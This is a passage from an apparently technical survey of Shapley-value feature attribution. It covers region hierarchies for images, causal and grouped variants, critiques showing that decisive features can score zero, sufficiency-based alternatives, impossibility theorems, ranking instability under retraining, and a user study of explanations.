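where Q is the set of pixels already visible. The other part is either entirely visible or entirely hidden, with equal weight. When the splitting stops, the pixels of the remaining region share its marginal contribution equally.

The shape of the tree affects the scores. Suppose a model outputs 1 when all four regions of an object are visible and 0 otherwise. If the tree first splits the regions into two pairs, each region gets 1/4, the same as its Shapley value. If the tree separates one region at a time, the first gets 1/2, the second 1/4 and the last two 1/8 each.

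ShapBPT, the method of Rashid and colleagues, builds the tree from the image itself. Starting from single pixels, it repeatedly merges two neighbouring regions, preferring mergers that keep the colour range, area and perimeter small. It then works down from the top of the tree, repeatedly splitting the region with the largest current score. Each split takes two model runs. Regions that follow the edges of objects should need fewer splits than rectangles, which matters because the computation needed to explore a balanced tree grows fourfold with each level.

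The researchers compared ShapBPT with the rectangular hierarchy and other methods in seven experiments, covering image classification, object detection, facial attributes and defects in hazelnuts. On average, ShapBPT did better than the rectangular hierarchy on all four measures. Two measures track the model's output as the highest-scoring pixels appear or disappear. The other two compare the highlighted area with a human outline of the object. In a small study, 20 people each ranked four explanations for each of four images by how much they helped in understanding the prediction. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings and the rectangular hierarchy in 6%.

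The outline measures and the preference study are weaker evidence about the model than the output measures. A tree that follows colour boundaries tends to produce tidy, object-shaped regions even when the model also relies on the background. For one vision transformer, the other methods gave the background a lot of importance and ShapBPT did not. Rashid and colleagues count this in ShapBPT's favour, but the background may have influenced that model. They also tested an artificial model whose output is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible, so the correct scores are known. This model has no interactions between pixels, so every hierarchy gives it the same scores once the splitting reaches single pixels. The test therefore shows how fast each hierarchy finds the object, but not which one divides credit better when regions interact.

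### Orders that put causes first

Asymmetric Shapley values also restrict the joining orders, but according to causes instead of groups. Suppose the lender knows that sex determines title. The only orders allowed are those in which sex (B) comes before title (C): A, B, C; B, C, A; and B, A, C. Title adds nothing in any of them, so it scores 0. The average contribution is 5/12 for income and 1/3 for sex.

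Kumar and colleagues say that a fully redundant feature leaves the other features' scores unchanged under this approach. Here, however, adding the title as a player changes income's score from 3/8. Income joins after sex in two of the three allowed orders, because the title can come before or after income when sex is first, but must come last when income is first. Restoring 3/8 for both income and sex requires a stricter rule that also places the title after income. The lender would have to justify that rule separately, because income doesn't cause anyone's title.

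B and C make the same marginal contribution to every coalition, yet one gets 1/3 and the other 0. The Owen value gives them equal scores if they share a group. Reversing the assumed causal direction would give sex a score of 0. Few people would get the direction wrong for sex and title, but it is much less obvious for features such as savings and employment history.

Users can specify the order of just one pair of features, of all the features, or anything in between. This flexibility causes the sensitivity to prior knowledge that Kumar and colleagues object to.

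### Stability and prior knowledge

Grouping features has a measurable benefit when several models fit the same data. In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) generated data in which X1 and X2 are nearly identical, X3 is independent of both, and the outcome is 3·X2·X3 plus a little noise. They trained two kinds of tree-based model on the same 25,000 cases. One model almost ignored X1, while the other relied on it heavily.

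The two models' predictions differed by only 0.09 (root mean square), but their marginal scores differed by 0.181 for X1 and 0.186 for X2. When X1 and X2 were treated as a single player, the two models' scores for that player differed by 0.052.

A second experiment used one kind of model, trained on five data sets that differed only in how much noise separated X1 from X2. The table gives the root-mean-square difference between each model's marginal scores and those of the true function. The models' predictions differed from the true function's by 0.056 to 0.071.

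| Noise level | X1 alone | X2 alone | X1 and X2 as one player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.674 | 0.682 | 0.038 |
| 0.001 | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.032 |
| 0.0025 | 0.284 | 0.288 | 0.029 |
| 0.005 | 0.214 | 0.228 | 0.044 |
| 0.01 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.027 |

As the two features became closer to being copies of each other, their separate scores became less related to the function that produced the data, but their grouped score hardly changed.

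Miroshnikov and colleagues prove why this works. If the groups are independent of one another, the values in the present groups give no information about the absent ones, so marginal and conditional filling define the same game between groups. The choice of filling then matters only within groups, and two models that agree on all real cases must get the same grouped scores. For the lender, the rules A AND B and A AND B AND C both give 3/8 to income and 3/8 to the group of sex and title with either filling.

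Real features seldom fall into independent groups. Miroshnikov and colleagues also trained two models on credit-card data with 20 features and grouped the features by how strongly they depend on each other. They used a relative of the Owen value, the two-step Shapley value, which first scores members in a game within their group and then shares any remaining difference from the group's score equally among them. They tried 15, 12, 10 and 6 groups. The two models' group scores always differed less than their individual scores, but the difference shrank to roughly the size of the difference in predictions only with 6 groups, when the explanation is quite coarse.

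The grouping also changed the ranking. The customer's credit limit ranked above each of the six monthly bill amounts, which are closely related, but below the six as a group.

Measuring dependence still requires judgement, because the analyst must choose the measure and the cut-off. In a test with seven artificial features in three independent groups, a measure that detects curved relationships recovered the three groups. Ordinary correlation, with the same cut-off, split the features into six groups. It did not detect, for example, that the paired values of two features always lay close to a circle.

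The case for grouping features is strongest when they are near-copies or different records of the same thing, because anyone with the data can check this. Chen and colleagues suggest grouping features when they describe the same characteristic and there is no single sensible way to record it. Under this test, different records of late payments would be grouped together, but income would not be grouped with them. Causal orders and groups based on meaning alone are harder to check, and the table of partitions shows how much freedom they give an analyst to choose a convenient answer.

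For the discrimination audit, the most defensible figure is the group score of 3/8 for sex and title together. It is the same under either filling method, and further copies don't lower it as long as the auditor finds them and adds them to the group. However, it can't show which of the two columns the model uses.

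## Zero scores for features that decide the prediction

The only feature that determines a prediction can score zero, even when the features are independent, each is its own player and the calculation is exact. Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang, later joined by Olivier Létoffé, have published examples of this since 2023. They conclude that the standard game is wrong for explaining models and propose a different one.

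### A fixed tariff that scores zero

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a model with two yes-or-no features, x1 and x2. The model outputs 1 when x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs −1/2 if x2 = 0 and 3/2 if x2 = 1.

Suppose a model predicts a household's energy bill, where x1 = 1 means a fixed tariff and x2 = 1 means winter. Households on the fixed tariff pay 1 in either season. The others pay 3/2 in winter and receive a credit of 1/2 in summer for their solar power. We explain the predicted bill for a household on the fixed tariff in winter, the input (1, 1). All four inputs are equally likely, so marginal and conditional filling give the same game.

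| Coalition S | Outputs to average | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| {1} | 1, 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 |

The tariff adds 1/4 if it joins first and subtracts 1/4 if it joins second. Each order has weight 1/2, so the tariff scores 1/8 − 1/8 = 0. The season adds 1/2 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so it scores 1/4. The season therefore gets all the credit for the difference between this bill and the average one, although this household would pay the same in summer.

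The tariff's average score is zero because its scores against individual baselines cancel. Against a baseline household on the variable tariff in summer, the tariff scores 1/2 and the season scores 1. Against one on the variable tariff in winter, the tariff scores −1/2 and the season scores 0. Both features score 0 against the two fixed-tariff baselines. A feature can also score zero because it matches its baseline, and the zero scores in Tic-Tac-Toe have a third cause.

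An exact zero requires a numerical coincidence. If households on the variable tariff pay a in summer and b in winter, the tariff scores (4 − a − 3b)/8 and the season scores (b − a)/8, so the tariff scores zero only when a + 3b = 4. The reversed ranking occurs over a much wider range of values. When a = −1/2, for example, the season has the larger absolute score for every b between 1 and 5/2.

### Sufficient sets and relevant features

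The claim that the tariff "settles" the bill has a precise meaning in logic. A set of features S is sufficient for the prediction at x if fixing those features also fixes the output, whatever values the other features take:

$$f(z)=f(x)\quad\text{for every input } z \text{ with } z_S=x_S$$

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. In the energy example, {1} and {1, 2} are both sufficient, but only {1} is minimal, so the tariff is relevant and the season is not. Without the minimality condition, every feature would count as relevant, because the set of all features is always sufficient.

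One can also ask which features would have to change for the output to change. Together, the minimal sets that answer this question give the same list of relevant features. This household's bill can change if only the tariff changes, but not if only the season does.

An example from Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, shows that yes-or-no outputs don't avoid the problem. Their classifier returns x2 if x1 = 1 and x3 if x1 = 0. With all eight inputs equally likely, the Shapley values at two inputs are:

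| Explained input | Output | Minimal sufficient sets | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | {1, 2} and {2, 3} | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | {1, 2} | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 |

At (1, 1, 1), x1 is relevant but scores zero. At (1, 0, 1), x3 is irrelevant but scores 1/8, because setting x3 to 1 raises the expected output when x1 is unknown.

### From Boolean classifiers to smooth models

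Huang and Marques-Silva found their first examples by a brute-force search through Boolean functions with few features, which left open whether the problem was confined to very small functions. Later in 2023, their paper *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proved that functions with this problem exist for any number of features above a small minimum. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gave a shorter version of the argument based on a decision tree with four features. A revised version of that paper appeared in *Communications of the ACM*.

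*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports the same problem in initial experiments on publicly available classifiers, which addresses the possible objection that the examples are artificial. It also argues that if realistic models avoid this problem, researchers should identify the families of models for which this can be proved.

Another objection was that the problem may come from averaging a classifier's class labels as if they were numbers. This objection doesn't apply to the energy model, whose outputs are ordinary quantities. But that model has only three different outputs and jumps between them. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) removed these restrictions in stages in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*.

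Their first model has infinitely many possible outputs but still jumps. The second is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Researchers value this property because it limits how far a small disturbance can move a prediction. Both features range from 0 to 2, and the explained input is (1, 1). The output is 1 everywhere on the line x1 = 1, so fixing x1 at 1 still determines the output. Away from that line, the slope depends on x2. In one version, when x2 is at most 1, the output rises with slope 1 to the left of the line and slope 2 to the right. At x2 = 2, the slopes are 8 and 1. These slopes make the four averages the same as in the energy example, so the scores are again 0 and 1/4.

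This model still has a kink at x1 = 1. Létoffé and colleagues sketch how to replace the function near the kink with polynomials that leave the averages unchanged, which gives examples that are differentiable any chosen number of times.

Continuity, smoothness and a large number of features therefore don't rule out zero scores for decisive features. But the examples are all constructed functions, so we can't tell from them how often a trained model gives a decisive feature a score near zero.

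### What a score of zero means

Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading when a relevant feature gets zero or an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) makes the underlying assumption explicit. It argues that if Shapley values correctly measured importance, they would be tightly connected to the features a rigorous selection method picks out.

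Defenders of SHAP can accept the arithmetic but reject this assumption. A SHAP score is the average signed change in the expected output when someone learns a feature's value. A person who knows nothing about the household expects a bill of 3/4, and learning that it has a fixed tariff raises this to 1. A person who already knows that it is winter expects 5/4, and learning about the tariff lowers this to 1. These changes average to zero, so zero is the correct score, even though the tariff determines the bill. On this view, the examples show that a feature's average effect is different from its logical relevance, and SHAP isn't wrong for measuring only the average effect.

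This defends the definition well, but not how people read the scores. Marques-Silva and colleagues repeatedly cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko for the reading that a value of 0 indicates no contribution. A household that read its explanation this way would conclude that its tariff didn't matter, and might expect a lower bill in summer. An analyst who examined only the highest-ranked features could make the same mistake.

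In the energy example, the standard game written in terms of unanimity games has a weight of 1/4 for the tariff, 1/2 for the season and −1/2 for the pair. The tariff's score is its own 1/4 plus half of the pair's −1/2, which is zero. A summary of the same game that listed the interaction separately would be less misleading because it would show that the tariff has an effect, though it would not directly show that the tariff fixes the bill.

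### Giving sufficient sets a value of 1

Since the trouble comes from averaging outputs, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep the Shapley formula and replace the characteristic function:

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the energy example, v is 1 for {1} and {1, 2}, and 0 for ∅ and {2}. The tariff adds 1 in both joining orders and the season adds nothing, so the tariff's score is 1 and the season's is 0. For the Boolean classifier, the new scores are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 at (1, 1, 1), and 1/2, 1/2 and 0 at (1, 0, 1).

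The Shapley–Shubik index of 1954 uses the same kind of game to measure voting power. A coalition of voters either wins or loses, and a voter's score is the proportion of joining orders in which that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A feature's new score is likewise the proportion of orders in which fixing that feature settles the prediction.

Under this game, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Any sufficient set that contains an irrelevant feature also contains a minimal sufficient set without it, so removing the feature leaves the set sufficient. A relevant feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set that stops being sufficient without it, so it adds 1 in at least one ordering of the features. No negative contributions can cancel this, because adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient. The uniqueness theorem applies to the new game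 as it did to the old one.

The new scores also don't depend on numerical labels for classes. A model that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and birds has no meaningful average class, but we can still ask whether a set of pixels guarantees the answer "cat".

Létoffé and colleagues also define a graded version, in which v(S) is the proportion of matching inputs that give the same prediction. This gives the tariff 1/2 and the season 0. They modified the SHAP software to approximate these scores and tested it on six small decision trees from their earlier work, covering 112 inputs. The ordinary software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the modified version did so for none. However, when a Boolean classifier outputs 1, the proportion of matching inputs with the same prediction is their average output, so the graded game is the standard game and x1 still scores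 zero at (1, 1, 1).

### What the repair gives up

The 0-or-1 game ignores the size of an effect. If the winter bill on the variable tariff were 1,000 instead of 3/2, the scores would still be 1 and 0. For the lender's model 2·x1 + x1·x2 at (1, 1), only the full set guarantees an output of exactly 3, so income and repayment record get 1/2 each. With a zero baseline, the ordinary scores were 2.5 and 0.5, which at least show that income accounts for most of the output. The new scores are also never negative, so they don't show which features counted against a rejected applicant.

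For numerical outputs, users can set a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same, and this choice can greatly change the attribution scores. If the lender treats outputs within 1 point as equal, income alone becomes sufficient, and the attribution scores change from 1/2 each to 1 for income and 0 for the other feature. In the energy example, a tolerance of 1/2 makes bills of 3/2 and 1 count as equal. The season then becomes sufficient too, and both features get 1/2. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* states this same tolerance for the example but treats the two bills as different.

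Sufficiency also depends on which inputs count as possible. In the earlier approval example, the rules "income AND sex" and "income AND sex AND title" produce the same decision for every real applicant. If all combinations count, income, sex and title score 1/2, 1/2 and 0 under the first rule and 1/3 each under the second. If only real applicants count, they score 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 under both rules, but then title gets credit even when the model doesn't use it. The new game therefore requires the same choice as the one between marginal and conditional filling. It also doesn't account for how likely an input is, so a single very rare exception can make a set insufficient.

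The game's inventors, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), acknowledge in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* that it can also discard important information, because it gives every insufficient set a value of zero. An insufficient set that rules out nearly every way of changing the prediction gets the same value as one that rules out hardly any. In an image classifier, if only the set of all pixels is sufficient, every pixel gets the same score. Huang and colleagues propose two further scores that measure how effectively each feature excludes adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that change the prediction.

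Exact calculation also becomes harder. Algorithms can compute ordinary SHAP scores exactly in polynomial time for a class of Boolean circuits that includes binary decision trees, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the 0-or-1 scores for this class is NP-hard. Fast exact methods exist when the model's output can be listed for every possible input, which is feasible only for small models.

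### Comparing nuSHAP with SHAP

*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) describes nuSHAP, a program that estimates the 0-or-1 scores. It samples the orders in which features join a set, and it tests whether a set is sufficient on a sample of inputs rather than all of them. A set passes if every sampled input that matches the explained input on those features gets the same prediction as the explained input.

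The guarantee that irrelevant features score zero holds for the sample, but not necessarily for the model. In the energy example, suppose the sample lacks the household on the variable tariff in winter. No remaining winter household has a different bill, so {2} passes the test, and the season scores 1/2 although it is irrelevant to the model.

They compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on eleven data sets, explaining 50 predictions for each tabular data set and 20 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One data set consists of Connect Four positions, with a feature for each of the board's 42 squares and three possible outcomes. For each prediction, nuSHAP used the same sampled inputs as SHAP.

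The comparison used rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of a ranking. If A_d and B_d are the top d features in the two rankings, the version for the top five is

$$\mathrm{RBO}=\sum_{d=1}^{5}\Big(\frac12\Big)^{d}\,\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d}$$

Agreement on the first feature alone contributes 1/2. The table gives the mean overlap when SHAP's features are ranked by signed score and when they are ranked by absolute score. The last column gives the formula's average for two random rankings.

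| Data set | Features | Model | Signed | Absolute | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 14 | Logistic regression | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| corral | 6 | Logistic regression | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| iris | 4 | Decision tree | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | 6 | Decision tree | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Connect Four | 42 | Nearest neighbours | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spambase | 57 | Nearest neighbours | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
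| spectf | 44 | Nearest neighbours | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| clean1 | 166 | Boosted trees | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| coil2000 | 85 | Boosted trees | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| dna | 180 | Boosted trees | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | 784 | Convolutional network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that the two sets of scores are essentially uncorrelated. That fits MNIST but is too strong for Connect Four, where the overlap is low but about five times what chance would give, and for iris, where the rankings mostly agree.

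The overlap cannot reach 1, because the five weights add up to only 31/32, yet they also find it surprising that it never does. Two identical rankings would score 0.97, or 0.94 for iris, which has only four features. The highest overlaps they report are 0.97 for corral and mux6 and 0.94 for iris, so some of the rankings probably matched completely.

On Connect Four, nuSHAP took an average of 4.5 seconds per prediction and SHAP took 21.7, although nuSHAP started from inputs that SHAP had already generated. On the smallest data sets, SHAP was faster.

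The clearest comparisons are corral and mux6. Their six yes-or-no features allow only 64 inputs, and the samples contained nearly all of them, so nuSHAP's tests of sufficiency were almost exact. The mean overlaps of about 0.5 and 0.7 are well below 0.97, so the two games rank features differently on ordinary trained models. For MNIST, the tests used about 2,930 sampled inputs in place of every possible setting of 784 pixels, so missing counterexamples could account for some of the disagreement.

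Marques-Silva and colleagues take the 0-or-1 game as the standard, so they count each difference in ranking as an error by SHAP. Someone interested in average effects could count the same differences as errors by nuSHAP. To find out which ranking is more useful, researchers would have to test both on a task, such as predicting how the model's output changes when someone changes a feature.

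## What can be inferred about a model from its scores

A positive score for a feature does not reliably show that raising the feature would raise the model's output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for many kinds of model, drawing this conclusion from the score can be no better than guessing.

Their theorem covers SHAP, integrated gradients and any other method that is both linear and complete, which is their word for efficient.

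### One score for opposite behaviours

Two models with a single feature are enough to show the problem. The baseline is 0 and the explained input is 1.

$$g(x)=x\qquad\qquad h(x)=\begin{cases}3x & \text{if } x\le \tfrac12\\ 2-x & \text{if } x>\tfrac12\end{cases}$$

A feature can have the same Shapley score in two models even if a small change in that feature moves their outputs in opposite directions. Suppose models g and h each have one feature, scored at an input of 1 against a baseline of 0. Between those points, g rises steadily from 0 to 1, while h rises from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output from baseline to input, so the single feature scores 1 in both models. But if the feature increases from 1 to 1.1, g rises to 1.1 and h falls to 0.9.

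Averaging over baselines doesn't solve this. If the baselines are spread evenly between 0 and 1, g has an average output of 0.5 and scores 0.5, while h has an average output of 1 and scores 0. This distinguishes g from h, but a third model can get the same score as g even though its output falls near the explained input. Its output rises linearly from −2 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 1/2, then falls linearly to 1 at x = 1, so its average is also 0.5.

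The construction extends to any number of features. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, the score of feature i is

$$\phi_i=g_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}\big[g_i(X_i)\big]$$

where the average runs over the baselines. We can make g_i rise, fall or stay flat near the explained input, then choose its values further away to give any score we like.

A rule for reading the scores must therefore treat the rising and falling models alike. If it outputs "rising" with probability p for these scores, it is right with probability p about the first model and 1 − p about the second. Bilodeau and colleagues express this in terms of statistical testing. They define sensitivity as the rule's worst success rate on models that have the behaviour in question, and specificity as its worst success rate on models that lack it. Under the theorem's conditions, the two add up to at most 1, which is no better than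 tossing a coin.

### What the theorem assumes

The class of possible models has to be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the explained input doesn't restrict its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. A user who knows that the model is a straight line can rule out h, so a score of 1 does show them that the output rises.

Some of the baselines must also lie outside the range of inputs the user is asking about. If we use 0.9 as the only baseline in the example, g scores 0.1 and h scores −0.1, so both signs are correct. A baseline this close to the explained input makes the score a test of local behaviour. Baselines drawn from a whole data set are usually much further away.

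The theorem covers SHAP with marginal filling but does not settle whether the conditional version also fails. When the features are independent, however, the two versions give the same scores, so the conditional version fails in that case too.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could still be the true one. By this standard, SHAP explanations are not informative for someone who knows only that the model is a decision tree. Gradients are also uninformative for differentiable functions, so the problem isn't limited to complete and linear methods. They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative, and discuss how to modify the algorithms to meet them.

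### Questions about changes and questions about differences

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their theorem to three common uses of attribution scores. The first is recourse, where a refused applicant wants to know which change would lead to approval. The second is local sensitivity, where an engineer might ask whether a small measurement error could alter the output. The third is the search for spurious features, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray.

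A feature's Shapley score depends on how the explained input differs from the baseline, so it may not show how the model would respond to other changes to that input. Suppose a model's output depends on one feature. If the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 and levels off before the explained input, the feature gets a score of 1, although small changes to the explained input have no effect. If the output rises to 1 and then drops back to 0 at the explained input, the feature gets a score of 0, although the slope there may be steep.

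In an additive model with a single baseline, resetting a feature to its baseline value changes the output by exactly the negative of its score. In the one-feature example, a score of 1 therefore means that the output falls by 1. When features interact, the score is an average of such differences over coalitions, so the effect of resetting one feature in the explained input can be larger or smaller than in the additive case, or have the opposite sign.

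Under baseline or marginal filling, a feature the model doesn't use scores zero, so an exactly computed nonzero score for the X-ray label proves that the model uses the label for at least some inputs. It doesn't show whether removing the label from this X-ray would change the diagnosis. A score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the label, because even a feature that determines the prediction can score zero.

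### Scores on trained models and direct queries

The theorem covers the worst case, but on average scores can do better than guessing. Suppose a function goes from the baseline to the explained input in equal steps, each up or down by 1 with equal probability, and continues past the input in the direction of its last step. The sign of the score always matches the local direction with one step, but it matches 75% of the time with three steps, 69% with five, and 59% with 21. The more often the function changes direction, the less can be inferred from the total difference about any one part of it. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a result of this type, in which the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

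Experiments on five tabular and three image data sets tested how well scores answer such questions in practice. The ROC curves, which show the share of true cases a rule detects at each rate of false alarms, were close to those of random guessing. These results are stronger evidence against everyday use of the scores than the theorem alone, because nobody designed these models to defeat the explanation method.

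They propose instead to state the question precisely and then run the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For h, one extra evaluation at 1.1 shows that the output falls. For a refused applicant, one could list the changes the applicant can make, sample combinations of them and count how many lead to approval.

One of their examples takes about 20,000 evaluations. For a similar task, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 18,400 evaluations are enough to estimate, within 0.01 and with 95% confidence, the proportion of sampled changes that lead to approval. This number doesn't depend on how many features the model has. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated a worst-case number of samples for Shapley values that was more than three times as large, and it applied to each feature separately.

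Querying a model directly requires access to it, which an applicant rarely has. The queries show how the model's output responds to changed inputs, so they can't show whether a higher income would change the applicant's other circumstances. Each new question also requires new evaluations of the model, but people often want a single set of scores because they haven't yet decided what to ask.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

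So far the model has been fixed. In practice, a company retrains its models, and two versions with equal accuracy can rank the same features differently. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, examine rankings of features by their importance over a whole data set, usually the average absolute SHAP score. They define three properties that people might want from such a ranking:

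- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever that model gives the first a higher importance.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in some order, with no ties. This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of Bilodeau and colleagues.

Suppose A and B are nearly identical features with the same spread, and training can produce either 0.9·A + 0.1·B or 0.1·A + 0.9·B. The two models make almost the same predictions, but A has the higher importance in the first and B in the second. A complete ranking places one feature above the other, and a stable ranking keeps that order for both models. Either order is wrong for one of the models, so no ranking can be complete, stable, and faithful.

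The proof requires only two models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders. Such models are easy to construct if swapping the two columns leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Swapping the columns' roles in any model that gives them unequal importance produces an equally accurate model with the reverse ranking.

Caraker and colleagues checked the argument in Lean 4, a program that verifies proofs. Their code contains 305 theorems and lemmas, most of them short. The only assumption behind the central result is that the two opposing models exist. Their formulas for the size of the effect use further assumptions. One is that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it, which holds only roughly in boosted trees of depth six.

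### How often rankings change

Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary retraining produces opposing models. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on a breast cancer data set with 569 cases and 30 measurements of cell nuclei. The flip rate in the table is how often the models disagreed about the order of two features. Its maximum is about 50%. In the table, "worst" refers to the largest values in a sample.

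| Pair of features | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

The ranking of two correlated features is unstable only if they are also similarly important. In a dataset of 32,581 Lending Club loans, the three most correlated pairs had correlations of 0.50 to 0.86, and none had an unstable ranking.

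Some of the instability in the breast cancer test came from the evaluation. When each model had its own split of the data into training and test cases, 162 of the 435 pairs of features had flip rates above 10%, compared with 102 when every model used the same split. When the training procedure used no random sampling, all 50 models gave the same ranking, but training on different subsets of the cases made the rankings unstable again.

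A survey of 77 public data sets used 20 models for each. It counted a data set as unstable if, for at least one pair of correlated features, three or more of the 20 models disagreed with the rest about which feature was more important. 52 data sets (68%) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with at least 20 features. Caraker and colleagues describe the 68% as the share of data sets in which the most important feature changes, but a change in the order of two minor features also counted. Data sets with more features have more pairs whose order can change, which probably explains part of their higher rate of instability.

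A simulation of loan decisions, which is closer to what an individual would experience, used 25 models and five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason given depended on which model the explanation came from.

### Averaging the scores of several models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging their importance scores. Interchangeable features then get nearly equal averages, which the analyst reports as a tie. Like grouping near-copies into one player, this gives up completeness for stability.

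For worst perimeter and worst area, the flip rate was still 30% when scores were averaged over 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, probably because the test had only 50 models to draw from, so each average used the same 50. The paper's formula gives about 120 as the number of models needed for a flip rate of 5%.

SHAP scores averaged over many models describe what the training procedure tends to produce, but they can't replace an explanation of the model that refused a particular applicant. If that model relies on salary and its retrained version relies on bonus, the two explanations should differ. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP computes each model's scores correctly. For debugging, they advise reporting the single model's scores with a warning.

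The claim that a SHAP audit for hidden discrimination amounts to a coin flip is about which of two correlated features the next training run will favour. It doesn't apply to an auditor who wants to know what the deployed model does, because that model is fixed. But an auditor who wants to approve the training procedure, or a scientist who wants to name the strongest predictor of a disease, can't rely on one model's ranking.

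They also argue that conditional filling does not avoid the problem when the two features have equal effects and play the same causal role. Their experiment on this point used the SHAP software's "interventional" mode, which is marginal filling, so it provides little evidence about conditional scores.

In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose an index of how stable explanations are under small changes, such as adding noise to the input, adding a redundant feature or retraining the model. The index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the old and new scores, so an explanation that never changes gets 1. They report that SHAP and gradient-based methods were often unstable on brain signals, activity data, electricity load and images. But a method that gave every feature the same score for every model would also get 1. Sengupta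 and colleagues present the index as an addition to tests of faithfulness.

### Whether explanations help people decide

Unlike these results, the case reviews by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues show what people do with the scores. Five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Each participant reviewed cases from one or more of five data sets, covering maternal health, two kinds of credit, income and card fraud. Participants saw the model's risk score and, in most cases, a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley scores and a short text based on them. They then decided whether the case was a risk, said how confident they were and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

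All explanations had the same layout but used different Shapley variants, and some cases had no explanation, for comparison. The table gives odds ratios adjusted for case difficulty and participant experience. For accuracy and confidence, an odds ratio of 1 means the result was the same as with no explanation, while for clarity, 1 is the average over all explanations.

| How the variant fills in absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
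|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal filling | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each feature drawn separately from the data | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional filling | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered cases with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Cases whose model output is in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

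None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 0.14 to 0.23, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible. Accuracy depended much more on the error in the model's risk score, with an odds ratio of 0.19. Confidence rose substantially with conditional filling, altered cases and the mean baseline. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may therefore encourage people to trust a model without helping them notice its mistakes.

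The zero baseline did best on the deletion test but got the worst ratings for clarity. The variant that used cases from a chosen output range did best on the insertion test, which restores features in order of importance. It also concentrated the scores on the fewest features, but participants found it confusing too. Across individual cases, no measure predicted greater clarity or confidence, and explanations concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence.

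The comparison between variants is weakened by errors in the Shapley scores, which the researchers predicted with trained neural networks to produce explanations quickly. For the zero baseline, the network's top feature matched the top feature from a slower reference calculation about 90% of the time. The two features matched only 63% of the time for conditional filling and 53% for altered cases, the two variants that raised confidence most, so some of that extra confidence came from charts that put the wrong feature first.

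## Explaining an agent's moves, value estimates and results

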